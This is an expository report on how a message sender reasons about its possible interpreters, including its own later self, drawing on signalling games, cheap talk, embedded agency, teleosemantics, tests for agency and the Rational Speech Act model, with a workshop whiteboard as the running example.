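# How an agent works out who will interpret its message, itself included

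## Messages, interpreters and agents that are part of their world

An agent that sends a signal, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, has to judge which systems will interpret it, how each will interpret it and what each will then do. This is harder when the agent may itself be one of the interpreters, for instance when it reads its own message a day later. Researchers have studied parts of this problem in separate literatures, and nobody has named the whole problem. Smaldino (2024) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Signaling* that philosophers, economists, behavioural ecologists and anthropologists have studied signals "often independently". The work on agents that must reason about themselves comes from other fields, mostly decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence.

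Suppose an agent in a workshop with two drills knows that the right-hand one is faulty. Before leaving, it writes "Use the left drill" on the whiteboard. A colleague who knows the agent reads the message and guesses that something is wrong with the other drill. A stranger borrowing the workshop for an hour follows the message without suspecting a fault, or takes the wrong drill because they are standing on the far side of the bench. A camera over the door photographs the board every evening, and its software sorts the pictures by whether they contain writing. The next morning the agent sees its own handwriting, but by then it may have forgotten why it wrote the message.

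In this report, a *message* is any change an agent makes to the world because of how some system will respond to it as a sign. The *sender* is the agent that chooses the message. An *interpreter* is a system that takes the message as a sign of something and behaves differently because of it. The *audience* is every interpreter the message reaches, whether or not the sender intended them, so the stranger is part of the audience for a line meant for the colleague. The camera probably is too, but this working definition isn't precise enough to settle whether sorting pictures counts as taking something as a sign.

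The colleague may also learn from sawdust on the floor which drill the agent used last, but the agent did not drop it for that purpose, so it is not a message. Similarly, in Smaldino's example, a wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, but biologists call the limp a cue and not a signal because this does not benefit the deer. A reader who expects a warning whenever a drill is faulty also learns something from an empty board, and *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on the private conventions of single people, counts sending nothing among the possible signals. Leaving the board blank on purpose therefore counts as a message too, even if this stretches the word "change".

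### The Lewis signalling game

W. V. Quine had attacked the idea that signs can get their meaning by convention. The philosopher David Lewis defended it in *Convention* (1969), starting from very simple cases. One was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*).

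The smallest version of the model has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Chance determines the state. The sender sees the state but can only send a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Both players get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. In the workshop, the states are "only the left drill is sound" and "only the right drill is sound", and the acts are using the left drill and using the right drill. For now, the agent signals by drawing a circle or a cross instead of using English.

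A sender's rule assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal. Each player has four possible rules. If the two states are equally likely, each player's expected payoff is as follows.

| Sender's rule | Circle: use left. Cross: use right | Circle: use right. Cross: use left | Always use left | Always use right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle if left is sound, cross if right is | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
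| Cross if left is sound, circle if right is | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always circle | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always cross | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of rules in which neither player can gain by changing alone. The two cells with a payoff of 1 are Nash equilibria, and Lewis called them signalling systems. Economists would call them *separating equilibria*, because different states lead to different messages, so the message reveals the state. There are also four *pooling equilibria*, in which the sender draws the same mark whatever the state and the receiver always uses the same drill. These are stable too, although they look wasteful. A colleague who sees a circle every day has nothing to gain by attending to it, and if the colleague takes the left drill regardless, the agent has nothing to gain by drawing different marks for different states. *Signaling Games* (2007), a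 reference article in economics, defines separation a little more loosely than the table suggests, allowing the sender several signals for one state as long as no signal is used for two states.

The loss from pooling depends on how well the receiver would do without any information. Suppose the left drill is the sound one on 70 days out of 100. A colleague who learns nothing from the board will use the left drill every day and be right 70% of the time, so a signalling system improves the success rate by only 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the earlier case.

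The circle has opposite meanings in the two signalling systems, and nothing about a circle makes one meaning more correct than the other. Quine made the same point in his foreword to Lewis's book, where he wrote that the syllable "big" "could have meant 'small' for all we care". In this model, meaning depends on the sender's and receiver's rules together, because a circle that the agent draws only when the left drill is sound is of no use to a colleague who never looks. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe each rule as partly explaining the other. The sender makes signs in a certain way because of how the receiver will respond, and the receiver responds that way because of how the sender makes them.

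The zeros in the table are the worrying part for a sender who is unsure of its readers, because they show that being wrong about the reader's rule can be worse than saying nothing. If the agent draws a circle for "left" and the colleague has the opposite code, the colleague goes to the faulty drill every time. With an unreadable scribble, the colleague would have been right half the time.

Lewis explained how players come to share a pair of rules by assuming that they have common interests and common knowledge and choose rationally. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling without common knowledge or rational choice. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that trial-and-error learning and the imitation of successful players can produce it too. But these processes need repetition, with real successes and failures. The stranger reads the whiteboard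 only once, so the agent has to use an existing convention, which in practice means writing in a language and hoping the stranger understands it.

### Cheap talk

Writing on a whiteboard costs almost nothing and earns nobody any money. Economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines it as talk that does not directly affect payoffs. It can still affect them indirectly, because people respond to it.

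In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Her future employer, Rayco, does not, and thinks the two equally likely. If her ability is high, a demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco, and an undemanding job is worth nothing to either. If her ability is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco, and the demanding job is worth nothing to either. Sally has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe what she tells it. But if a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job (perhaps because it pays better and nobody checks the work), she would claim high ability whether or not it was true, and Rayco would have no reason to listen.

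Farrell and Rabin take a middle case from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Sally's ability now lies on a scale, and if it is *t*, she would like Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*, which is a bit higher. If she could name exact figures, she would always inflate them, Rayco would discount them, and she would inflate them further. Vague claims can still be credible. If Rayco recognises only a few broad bands of ability, claiming to be a whole band higher may exaggerate more than Sally wants, because it would land her in a job she cannot handle. The larger *b* is, the broader the bands have to be.

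Even when interests agree completely, there is always an equilibrium in which talk means nothing. Rayco ignores Sally, so she may as well babble, and since she babbles, Rayco is right to ignore her. Rayco then always gives her the undemanding job, because if she is equally likely to have high or low ability, that job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5. There are also endless equilibria with odd codes, such as "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, which work as well as English if Rayco knows the code. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling outcome absurd for people who share a language. They argue that real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This seems right about the colleague, but the argument rests mostly on introspection about how people talk, and it doesn't help the agent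 with the camera or with a visitor who cannot read English.

### The list of receivers

The set-up of these games specifies the receivers, and usually there is only one. Later models allow more. In *Persuading part of an audience* (2019), a cheap-talk model, the sender can send a private message to each of *n* receivers and cares only about the *k* most favourable responses, where *k* is less than *n*. She secretly picks a target group at random and gives everyone in it the message that works best for her. The message still carries some information, because no receiver knows whether they are a target. When *k* is small enough relative to *n*, the sender can get the outcome she likes best. But *n* is still fixed, so she never has to consider whether anyone else might see the message.

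The list also omits the sender, which follows from the definitions. *Signaling Games* defines the sender as the informed player and the receiver as the uninformed one, and nobody can be both about the same fact at the same time. Philosophers of convention have mostly left the sender out too. Andrei Marmor argued that a single person doesn't need conventions because she is not ignorant of her own past behaviour. *Convention for One* replies that people often forget things, so an earlier self can be the sender and a later self the receiver.

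### Agents inside the world they act on

The habit of leaving the agent out extends well beyond signalling games. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

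None of this holds for Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to affect and has no controller or screen. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so she can reason about herself and alter herself. Which action she takes is also a fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded* and agents like Alexei *dualistic*. Their formal example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it.

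The contrast also applies to messages, though their survey is not about them. Alexei sends his messages out through the controller to whatever reads them on the other side of the screen, so he can never come across one of his own. Emmy writes on a board in a room that she will walk back into. Her world may also be large enough to contain copies of her, and a copy might reach the board before she does. Game theory falls between the two pictures. It puts several agents into one world, but game theorists split that world into agent and non-agent parts and handle the agents specially, which Demski and Garrabrant consider "almost as bad as dualistic models of agency".

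Some recent work tries to do without the split. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses cover whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe. It can then treat what it learns about its own behaviour as evidence about other agents that resemble it, which a standard agent's beliefs do not allow.

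### A rule for choosing a message

One formula is enough to hold these pieces together. Let *A* stand for a possible audience, P(*A*) for the probability that this audience is the one the message reaches, and EU(*m* | *A*) for the expected utility to the sender of message *m* given that audience. The rule is then:

choose the message *m* that maximises Σ P(*A*) × EU(*m* | *A*), summed over all possible audiences *A*.

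This is a framing device made from ordinary expected-utility reasoning, and none of the works named above puts the question in this way.

In the drill example, each reader who ends up at the sound drill counts as 1. The colleague understands the circle, but a stranger does not and picks a drill at random. Both understand the sentence, but the effort of writing it subtracts 0.1, so it is not quite cheap talk. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to the colleague coming alone, 0.1 to a stranger coming alone and 0.3 to both coming. The circle is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.10. The sentence is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 1.20, so the agent should write the sentence. The sentence adds an average of half a point whenever a stranger comes, so it is worth the effort as long as the chance of a stranger coming is above 0.2.

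The message affects who reads it, so the rule needs a simple correction: P(*A*) should be P(*A* | *m*). For example, red capitals catch the eye of people who would have walked past a small circle.

The serious difficulty comes when the agent itself belongs to *A*. It may be there as its later self, as a copy running somewhere else, or at the moment of writing, when its choice of words may tell it something about itself. The agent can work out EU(*m* | *A*) for the camera in advance by photographing a few test boards and seeing where the software files them. It cannot do this for a reader that shares its own reasoning. Suppose it comes in tomorrow and finds the board blank. This means that both drills are sound if its practice is to write a line whenever a drill is faulty, but very little if it only writes when it has a minute to spare. So the agent must know its own practice before it can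 work out the value of a blank board, but the rule was supposed to choose that practice.

The colleague raises a milder version of this problem, since the colleague may also ask why the agent wrote what it did. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, which means holding one player's rule fixed and checking whether the other could gain by changing theirs. When the reader is a copy of the agent, it is unclear whether one may hold the reader's rule fixed, because the same procedure produces both the writer's rule and the reader's. Decision theorists disagree about this. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, causal decision theory treats an agent's choice as an independent intervention on the world, while evidential decision theory lets the agent treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

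An agent that knows itself very well can get stuck even earlier. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent already knows that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero. Working out what would follow from taking the five, by conditioning on that act, then means dividing zero by zero. Likewise, if the agent at the whiteboard can already predict that it will write "Use the left drill", the expected utility of writing any other line is undefined, so it has nothing to compare its choice with.

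## What makes something an interpreter

In the working definition, an interpreter takes a message as a sign of something and behaves differently because of it. An observer can see whether behavior changes, but it is harder to tell whether the system took the message as a sign. The colleague who reads "Use the left drill" clearly does, but the camera over the door may only be a device that ink happens to affect. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria that bear on this. Some are based on information, some on function, and others on whether it is useful to credit the system with beliefs and goals, or on how the system would change if its actions had different effects. Most of these people were thinking about minds or agents rather than readers of a message, so a sender needs to adapt their criteria before using them.

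Four cases show how the criteria differ. In the first, the agent is too hot and holds a warm mug of tea against the workshop thermostat until the heating goes off. If the thermostat is an interpreter, the warm mug is a message. In the second, a courier carries the agent's letter across town, but the letter is in a cipher for which the courier has no codebook. The third is the camera over the door, with its sorting software. In the fourth, a cloud of gas in space drifts by chance into the shape "1+1=2" for an instant. The gas could be a sign but not a reader. It is included because an account of taking something as a sign also needs an account of what signs are.

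### Information

The most generous criterion counts any system whose state correlates with the message. The usual measure is mutual information, which for a message *M* and a state *S* is

I(*M*; *S*) = Σ p(*m*, *s*) × log₂ [p(*m*, *s*) / (p(*m*) × p(*s*))],

summed over all pairs of message and state. It is zero when the two are independent and positive otherwise. Suppose the agent leaves the board blank on half of all evenings, writes "Use the left drill" on a quarter of them and "Use the right drill" on the remaining quarter. A sharp photograph then carries 1.5 bits about the message, which is all there is to know. The folder where the software puts the photograph carries 1 bit, because it separates writing from no writing but not left from right.

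This sets a limit on what anyone could learn from the folders, and a system whose state carries no information about the message cannot be responding to it. But a positive figure proves very little. The pen stirs the air in front of the board and the cleaner's cloth picks up ink, so the air and the cloth both end up in states that depend slightly on what the agent wrote. The courier does even better. If the cipher always turns the same text into the same code, a courier who memorises the code words carries as much information about the contents as the addressee does. (With a fresh random key for each letter, the code words alone would carry none.)

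Mutual information is also symmetric. The folder carries 1 bit about the board, so the board carries 1 bit about the folder, but nobody would call the board a reader of the camera. Abram Demski, who co-wrote the survey about Alexei and Emmy, asks in the informal essay *Teleosemantics!* why a map is about the territory and not the other way round.

The most serious problem with correlation is that it leaves no room for misreading. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined "indicating" so that an event indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given the event and normal background conditions, is certain to hold. Nothing can then indicate falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates a similar problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. If a belief represents whatever causes it, then hers represents "a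 cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's switch stands for "warm room or warm mug", so the agent has not fooled it.

The gas carries no information about arithmetic, because "1+1=2" is true whatever happens and nothing can vary with it. But if the criterion were how well a pattern fits the facts, the gas would meet it as well as a textbook does. *Teleosemantics!* raises this objection to theories of fit in general, because they accept accidental matches that have little to do with being about anything.

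### Function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan allows for mistakes by defining a message's meaning in terms of its reader's job. In her theory, every representation is a message from a producer to one or more consumers, which she sometimes calls interpreters, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. A message means whatever state of affairs has to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that earlier consumers did when selection favoured them. In one of her standard examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger at that place and time, so the splash means that there is danger then and there. It can mean this even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as enough have been true for diving to benefit beavers overall.

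The theory was built around living things, but it extends fairly easily to the workshop. The thermostat's maker designed the switch to keep the room comfortable, which works only if the sensor's state matches the room's temperature, so the mug causes a real error. The camera's software is a consumer of photographs, and it also makes a mistake if it files a smear of grease under "writing". Its job has nothing to do with drills, so for the software the agent's sentence means only that there is writing. The courier's job depends on the address being right but not on the letter being true, so the courier interprets only the envelope. These conclusions all seem right, and we could not have reached them by measuring correlation.

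The verdict on the thermostat needs some defence, because one could say that the thermostat is right about the temperature at its sensor. Dretske raised a similar problem about ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death, and it is unclear whether they have then made an error about oxygen or responded correctly to the local magnetic field. Millikan's theory has an answer because it starts from what the consumer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about frogs, which are not fed by the light reflected from prey or by the image on the retina. Similarly, a warm sensor is not enough to make anyone in the room comfortable.

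But this answer is of limited help to a sender, because function determines which readings would be correct, and the sender usually wants to know what will trigger the response. In Millikan's theory, the signal from the frog's eye means "frog food here", because the tongue's function is to catch food. Yet anything small, dark and moving will make the frog dart out its tongue.

The requirement of cooperation also excludes some interpreters that a sender should worry about. Suppose a wolf has learned that a splash means a beaver is nearby. Nothing has shaped the beaver's splash and the wolf's hunting to work together, so the wolf is not a consumer of the splash in Millikan's sense. But a beaver deciding whether to splash should still take the wolf into account.

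Demski's version keeps the central idea but plays down the biology. In *Teleosemantics!* a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The title is the philosophical term for theories, like Millikan's, that derive meaning from purpose. This account explains the asymmetry between map and territory, since the map-maker chooses marks to suit the land and leaves the land as it is. It also allows a whole set of beliefs to be wrong. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed picture of the streets around them and be wrong about all of it. If beliefs were about whatever they fitted best, it would be hard to say why this is a false picture of Paris.

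Lies are a problem for this account because a liar chooses words for their effect, not their accuracy. Demski replies in the follow-up, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, that a whole society works to keep words matched to things by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If Demski calls a hose a "wire", Demski means a hose, even though the word "wire" does not mean hose. Defining a statement's meaning instead by what the speaker is trying to do to the listener's mind would lead to an infinite regress, because the listener's thoughts would also need a meaning, which would depend on what those thoughts are meant to convey to someone else or to the listener's later self.

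The same essay uses the gas example to distinguish two senses of "optimised". In the historical sense, a thing is optimised only if some process actually shaped it, so the gas means nothing. In the structural sense, a thing is optimised if the hypothesis of optimisation predicts it well. That hypothesis is useless for gas in general but predicts this one patch at this one moment very well, so the gas does mean something. Demski sees a drawback to choosing either sense. The historical sense implies that Swampman, an imaginary man who forms by chance in a swamp with a working brain, has meaningless thoughts, because nothing has shaped them. Demski suggests that his thoughts might be meaningless at first and gain meaning quickly, as his brain starts correcting them against what he sees.

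James Diacoumis, whose objection prompted *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, replied that a working producer and consumer are what matter, whatever their history. Swampman has both, while the gas has neither. If a passing traveller reads the gas, the content is in the traveller's head and the gas is an "empty vehicle". Diacoumis admits that without a history it may be unclear which of several possible consumers fixes the content. This matters little to a sender, who has to consider all of a message's possible readers anyway.

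### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett asked how an observer can best predict a system, rather than what the system is. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and expecting it to act rationally on them. Dennett holds that the stance is worth taking where it is useful, as it is for a colleague but hardly ever for a rock.

The stance explains the courier well. In *Coded communication*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes messengers who pass on sentences such as "Heynya is noor" without the codebook. They may learn to talk as if they understood, asking each other whether Heynya is noor and answering yes. But if the sentence means that a certain tribe is planning an attack, a messenger who "believes that Heynya is noor" won't take the precautions they would take if they knew about the attack. The messenger has learned only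 that the sentence is true, whatever it means in the codebook.

Understanding can also be partial. If the code disguises only names, the message might read "Heynya is planning an attack". The messenger then knows that somebody is planning an attack, which may be enough reason to take precautions. If an earlier message described Heynya as powerful, the messenger can infer that the attacker is powerful. Schwarz thinks English works partly like this, since many people use "boson" to mean whatever the experts mean by it. A stranger who reads "The chuck on the right drill is loose" without knowing what a chuck is can still pick up the other drill.

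The intentional stance rules out fewer systems when it is defined precisely. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system by its policy, the probabilities of its next output after any history of inputs and outputs. They pair the policy with an imagined environment that receives the system's outputs, sends it inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system does not receive. If the policy maximises the probability of at least one success, an observer may treat the system as having that goal and believing it is in that environment, which need not resemble the real one.

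Every system has at least one such interpretation, because in an environment where success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including the random jostling of the gas. McGregor and colleagues also show that a policy can be the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them is too. For any deterministic policy, one can invent an environment in which the slightest deviation makes success permanently impossible. The thermostat can therefore be interpreted as wanting a comfortable room, or as believing that disaster will follow unless it switches exactly as it does.

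The authors acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that few observers would gain anything from the belief in disaster, but have no formula for this yet. The framework also cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, even though a hungry reader might respond faster to a note stating the first than to one stating the second.

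One of their examples shows how a sender could misjudge how a reader took a message by watching what the reader does. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that an agent has already succeeded and is in situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it is in situation Y, where it needs action B to succeed. It can't tell which situation it is in, and it only needs to succeed once. If B always works in Y, choosing A gives a 0.9 chance of at least one success, while choosing B makes success certain. The agent should therefore choose B, even though X is nine times as likely as Y. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour might wrongly conclude that it thinks it is in Y.

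### Endorsement

Demski has proposed another formal version of the stance, which starts from what the observer really believes. Alice *endorses* Bob's beliefs about *X* if learning them would lead her to adopt them:

P₁(*X* | "P₂(*X*) = *p*") = *p*.

P₁ stands for Alice's probabilities and P₂ for Bob's. The quotation marks show that Alice encounters Bob's belief as a fact about the world and has to interpret it as a belief. If both start at 50% on a coin toss and only Bob sees the coin land, Alice will endorse his belief about it, even if he is fallible, as long as she has no better information of her own.

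Choices need a slightly different definition. If Bob is choosing among three doors, an average estimate of 2 for the best door could mean that he favours the second door or that he has no idea. Alice therefore endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if she would choose the same option for that goal after learning which one he chose.

This handles the four cases well. Someone without a thermometer would endorse the thermostat as keeping the room at 20°C, but the agent holding the mug would not. Someone who had not seen the board would accept the camera's sorting as their own view of whether the board had writing on it, but would not learn from it which drill to avoid. Most people would endorse the courier's choice of route but ignore the courier's opinion on what the letter reports. The gas fails the test, since endorsement has to hold whatever the gas spells, and no sane observer would believe "1+1=3"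 because molecules had drifted into that shape.

Demski's definition still allows some trivial interpretations, however, because it makes the beliefs realistic but doesn't restrict the choice of goal. Alice will endorse anything, even a rock, as pursuing the goal of doing whatever it does.

Endorsement can also rank sources. If Alice still endorses Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but no longer endorses Bob after hearing Carol's, she trusts Carol more. Demski expected this ranking to be transitive, but a reader found a counterexample. In it, you want to match a hidden fair coin, and each of three advisers plays 0 or 1. Y looks at the coin and plays the right answer three times in four. Z also looks and is right 99 times in 100. X plays 1 when Z is wrong and 0 otherwise.

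If you hear X and Y, you follow Y, because X alone tells you nothing about the coin. If you hear Y and Z, you follow Z, who is right about 97% of the time when they disagree. So Z ranks above Y, and Y above X. But Z does not rank above X, because if you hear both and X plays 1, you know that Z has failed and do the opposite of what Z says. The same reader suggested that the ranking might become transitive if advisers could not talk about one another, but was not sure how to define this. The example matters to a sender with several readers, because a reader who understands nothing about drills may still know when the expert is wrong.

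Other readers objected that endorsement misses agents weaker than the observer. If Alice plays chess better than Bob, she will not copy his moves, and so she will not see him as trying to win. One critic pointed out that children are clearly agents even though adults do most things more competently. Demski replied that children often surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, so adults can still learn from their choices. When they can't, the observer can take up "smaller" perspectives, with less time, data or reach, from which the child's choice would be worth copying.

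Another comment gave a good example of such a perspective. An adult is better than a toddler at picking up a toy, but would probably be worse than the toddler at choosing the angle of every joint in the toddler's arm or the timing of every nerve impulse. So the toddler looks competent or clumsy depending on how finely one describes the task. I think Demski's answer works only by making agency depend on the perspective from which someone assesses it.

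### The causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

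Their worked example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap. A mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change will start choosing left, which shows that it is an agent.

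The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse would respond to a change in the cheese even if nothing further depended on the cheese, so the cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into algorithms and prove that, under stated assumptions, the algorithms recover the correct diagram of who decides what and for which goal.

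The thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The camera's software also fails. If the office started deleting the pictures in the "writing" folder instead of keeping them, the software would go on sorting as before, though the people who maintain it might change it. The gas doesn't adapt to anything. The courier passes, because a courier who learns that a bridge has closed will take another route.

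The courier passes this test without being able to read the letter, so the test identifies agents rather than interpreters. The camera's software responds to writing but is not an agent. A sender therefore has to ask separately whether something is an agent and whether it is an interpreter.

The method also fails when a human and a robot share a single payoff, because the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. The sender and receiver in Lewis's game share a payoff too, so a model that gave them a single payoff variable would merge the agent at the whiteboard with its colleague. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this in later work.

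A long comment under the team's online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, raises two other objections. The first is that most people think of agents as physical objects, and a thermostat plus the history of its design is a strange object. The second questions the assumption that a policy stays fixed during an interaction, because people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to one event. This objection is especially strong for messages, since a message is often such an event. A colleague who has always ignored the board may start reading it after one note says that the last person to ignore it lost a finger.

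### Dependence on the observer's frame

The thermostat counts as an agent only if the system includes its designers, so the verdict depends on where the observer draws the boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and note that their results also depend on which variables the model includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame.

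They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that applying each condition requires a decision that the system itself does not settle. The boundary is unclear in Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on the choice of causal variables. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can count as having that goal. The camera's software files different pictures differently, so it adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its sorting rule counts.

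Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their examples show that the observer has to make these choices, but are less convincing as evidence that the choices are arbitrary. They suggest, following Dennett, that one could choose frames by how well they predict. A sender has an even more definite standard, because it has a particular decision to make. An agent that wants the heating off this afternoon should draw the boundary around the thermostat, because the designers will play no part in turning it off. An agent writing to the manufacturer to ask for a better thermostat should include the designers. Each frame is correct for its purpose, and that purpose leaves the agent little freedom to choose the other frame.

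### What a sender needs to know

A system matters to the choice of message if its response changes an outcome the sender cares about, whether or not the system understands anything. The rule from the previous section compares messages by expected utility, so a system that responds the same way to all of them adds the same amount to each and doesn't affect the choice. For example, if nobody ever opens the camera's folders, the agent can ignore the camera.

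Now suppose that the landlord, who dislikes marks on the board, gets an alert whenever a picture goes into the "writing" folder, and charges the agent 0.6 each time. In the earlier example, the circle was worth 1.10 and the sentence 1.20. A blank board, which leaves each reader to pick a drill at random, is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The charge reduces the circle to 0.50 and the sentence to 0.60, so the agent should now leave the board blank. The software's sorting has changed the agent's best choice, even though the software understands nothing about drills. It doesn't affect the choice between the circle and the sentence, because it puts both in the same folder.

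The courier also matters for only some of the agent's choices. Two encrypted letters of the same size look alike to the courier, so the agent can choose between their contents without considering the courier. But the agent does need to consider the courier when deciding whether to encrypt, because a courier who can read that the letter recommends hiring someone cheaper may not deliver it.

The working definition can therefore stay loose. "Taking a message as a sign" need only mean that the system responds to some feature of the message in a way that could, in principle, be a mistake. This includes the thermostat and the camera's software but not the air in front of the board. The courier interprets the envelope but not the letter. A sender who is unsure about a borderline case loses little by including it, because a system whose response changes nothing adds nothing to the sum.

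Being an agent matters for a different reason. An agent may respond to the sender's reasons as well as to the message. Suppose the colleague finds out that both drills are sound and that the agent wants the right-hand one for itself. The sentence on the board hasn't changed, but obeying it no longer protects the colleague from anything. A reader that passes the causal test adapts when the effects of its actions change, so the colleague may well ignore the sentence. By contrast, the thermostat switches off the heating whatever the agent's reason for holding up the mug.

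The agent can therefore learn how the thermostat responds by trying a few mugs, and then rely on that response. With the colleague, it also has to consider what the colleague will think it is trying to do, and perhaps what the colleague expects it to consider. The difference is smaller over a longer period, because if enough people hold mugs against their thermostats, the manufacturer may find out why and put a cage around the sensor.

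## Predicting what a reader will make of a message

Before the agent can compare two messages, it has to predict what a reader will conclude from each. This is easiest when the agent and the reader share a language and the agent knows how deeply the reader thinks about other people's reasons. It is harder when the agent is unsure how deeply the reader thinks about them, and harder still when the two have no language in common. Paul Christiano's thought experiment about the universal prior describes a more extreme case, in which the senders do not know whether they have a reader.

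### A shared language

The philosopher H. P. Grice argued that people understand more than the literal meaning of what they hear because they assume the speaker is trying to be truthful, informative and reasonably brief. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this idea into a small mathematical model, the Rational Speech Act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model in three steps.

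The model starts with a literal interpreter, who hears a message *u* and rules out every state *s* in which it is false:

L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × T(*u*, *s*)

P(*s*) is the probability of the state before the message arrives, and T(*u*, *s*) is 1 if the message is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1. Next comes a sender, who imagines this interpreter and favours messages that would lead it to the right state:

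S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)))

C(*u*) is the cost of the message, and α is a rationality parameter. When α is close to 0, the sender picks almost at random among the true messages. When α is very large, it nearly always picks the best one. Finally, a pragmatic interpreter imagines this sender and works backwards from the message to the state that probably prompted it:

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*)

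In Frank and Goodman's example, the sender and the interpreter can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The sender has one of them in mind and can say only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The three objects are equally likely, words take no effort to say and α is 1, so the sender chooses each word in proportion to L₀(*s* | *u*).

A literal interpreter who hears "blue" gives each of the two blue objects a probability of 1/2. "Circle" would make the same interpreter certain of the blue circle, so a sender who means the blue circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue" (2/3 of the time against 1/3). For a sender who means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so it says each half the time. The pragmatic interpreter who hears "blue" compares how often each sender would say it, and gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) /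 (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

| Object | Literal reading of "blue" | Chance that the sender says "blue" for it | Pragmatic reading of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

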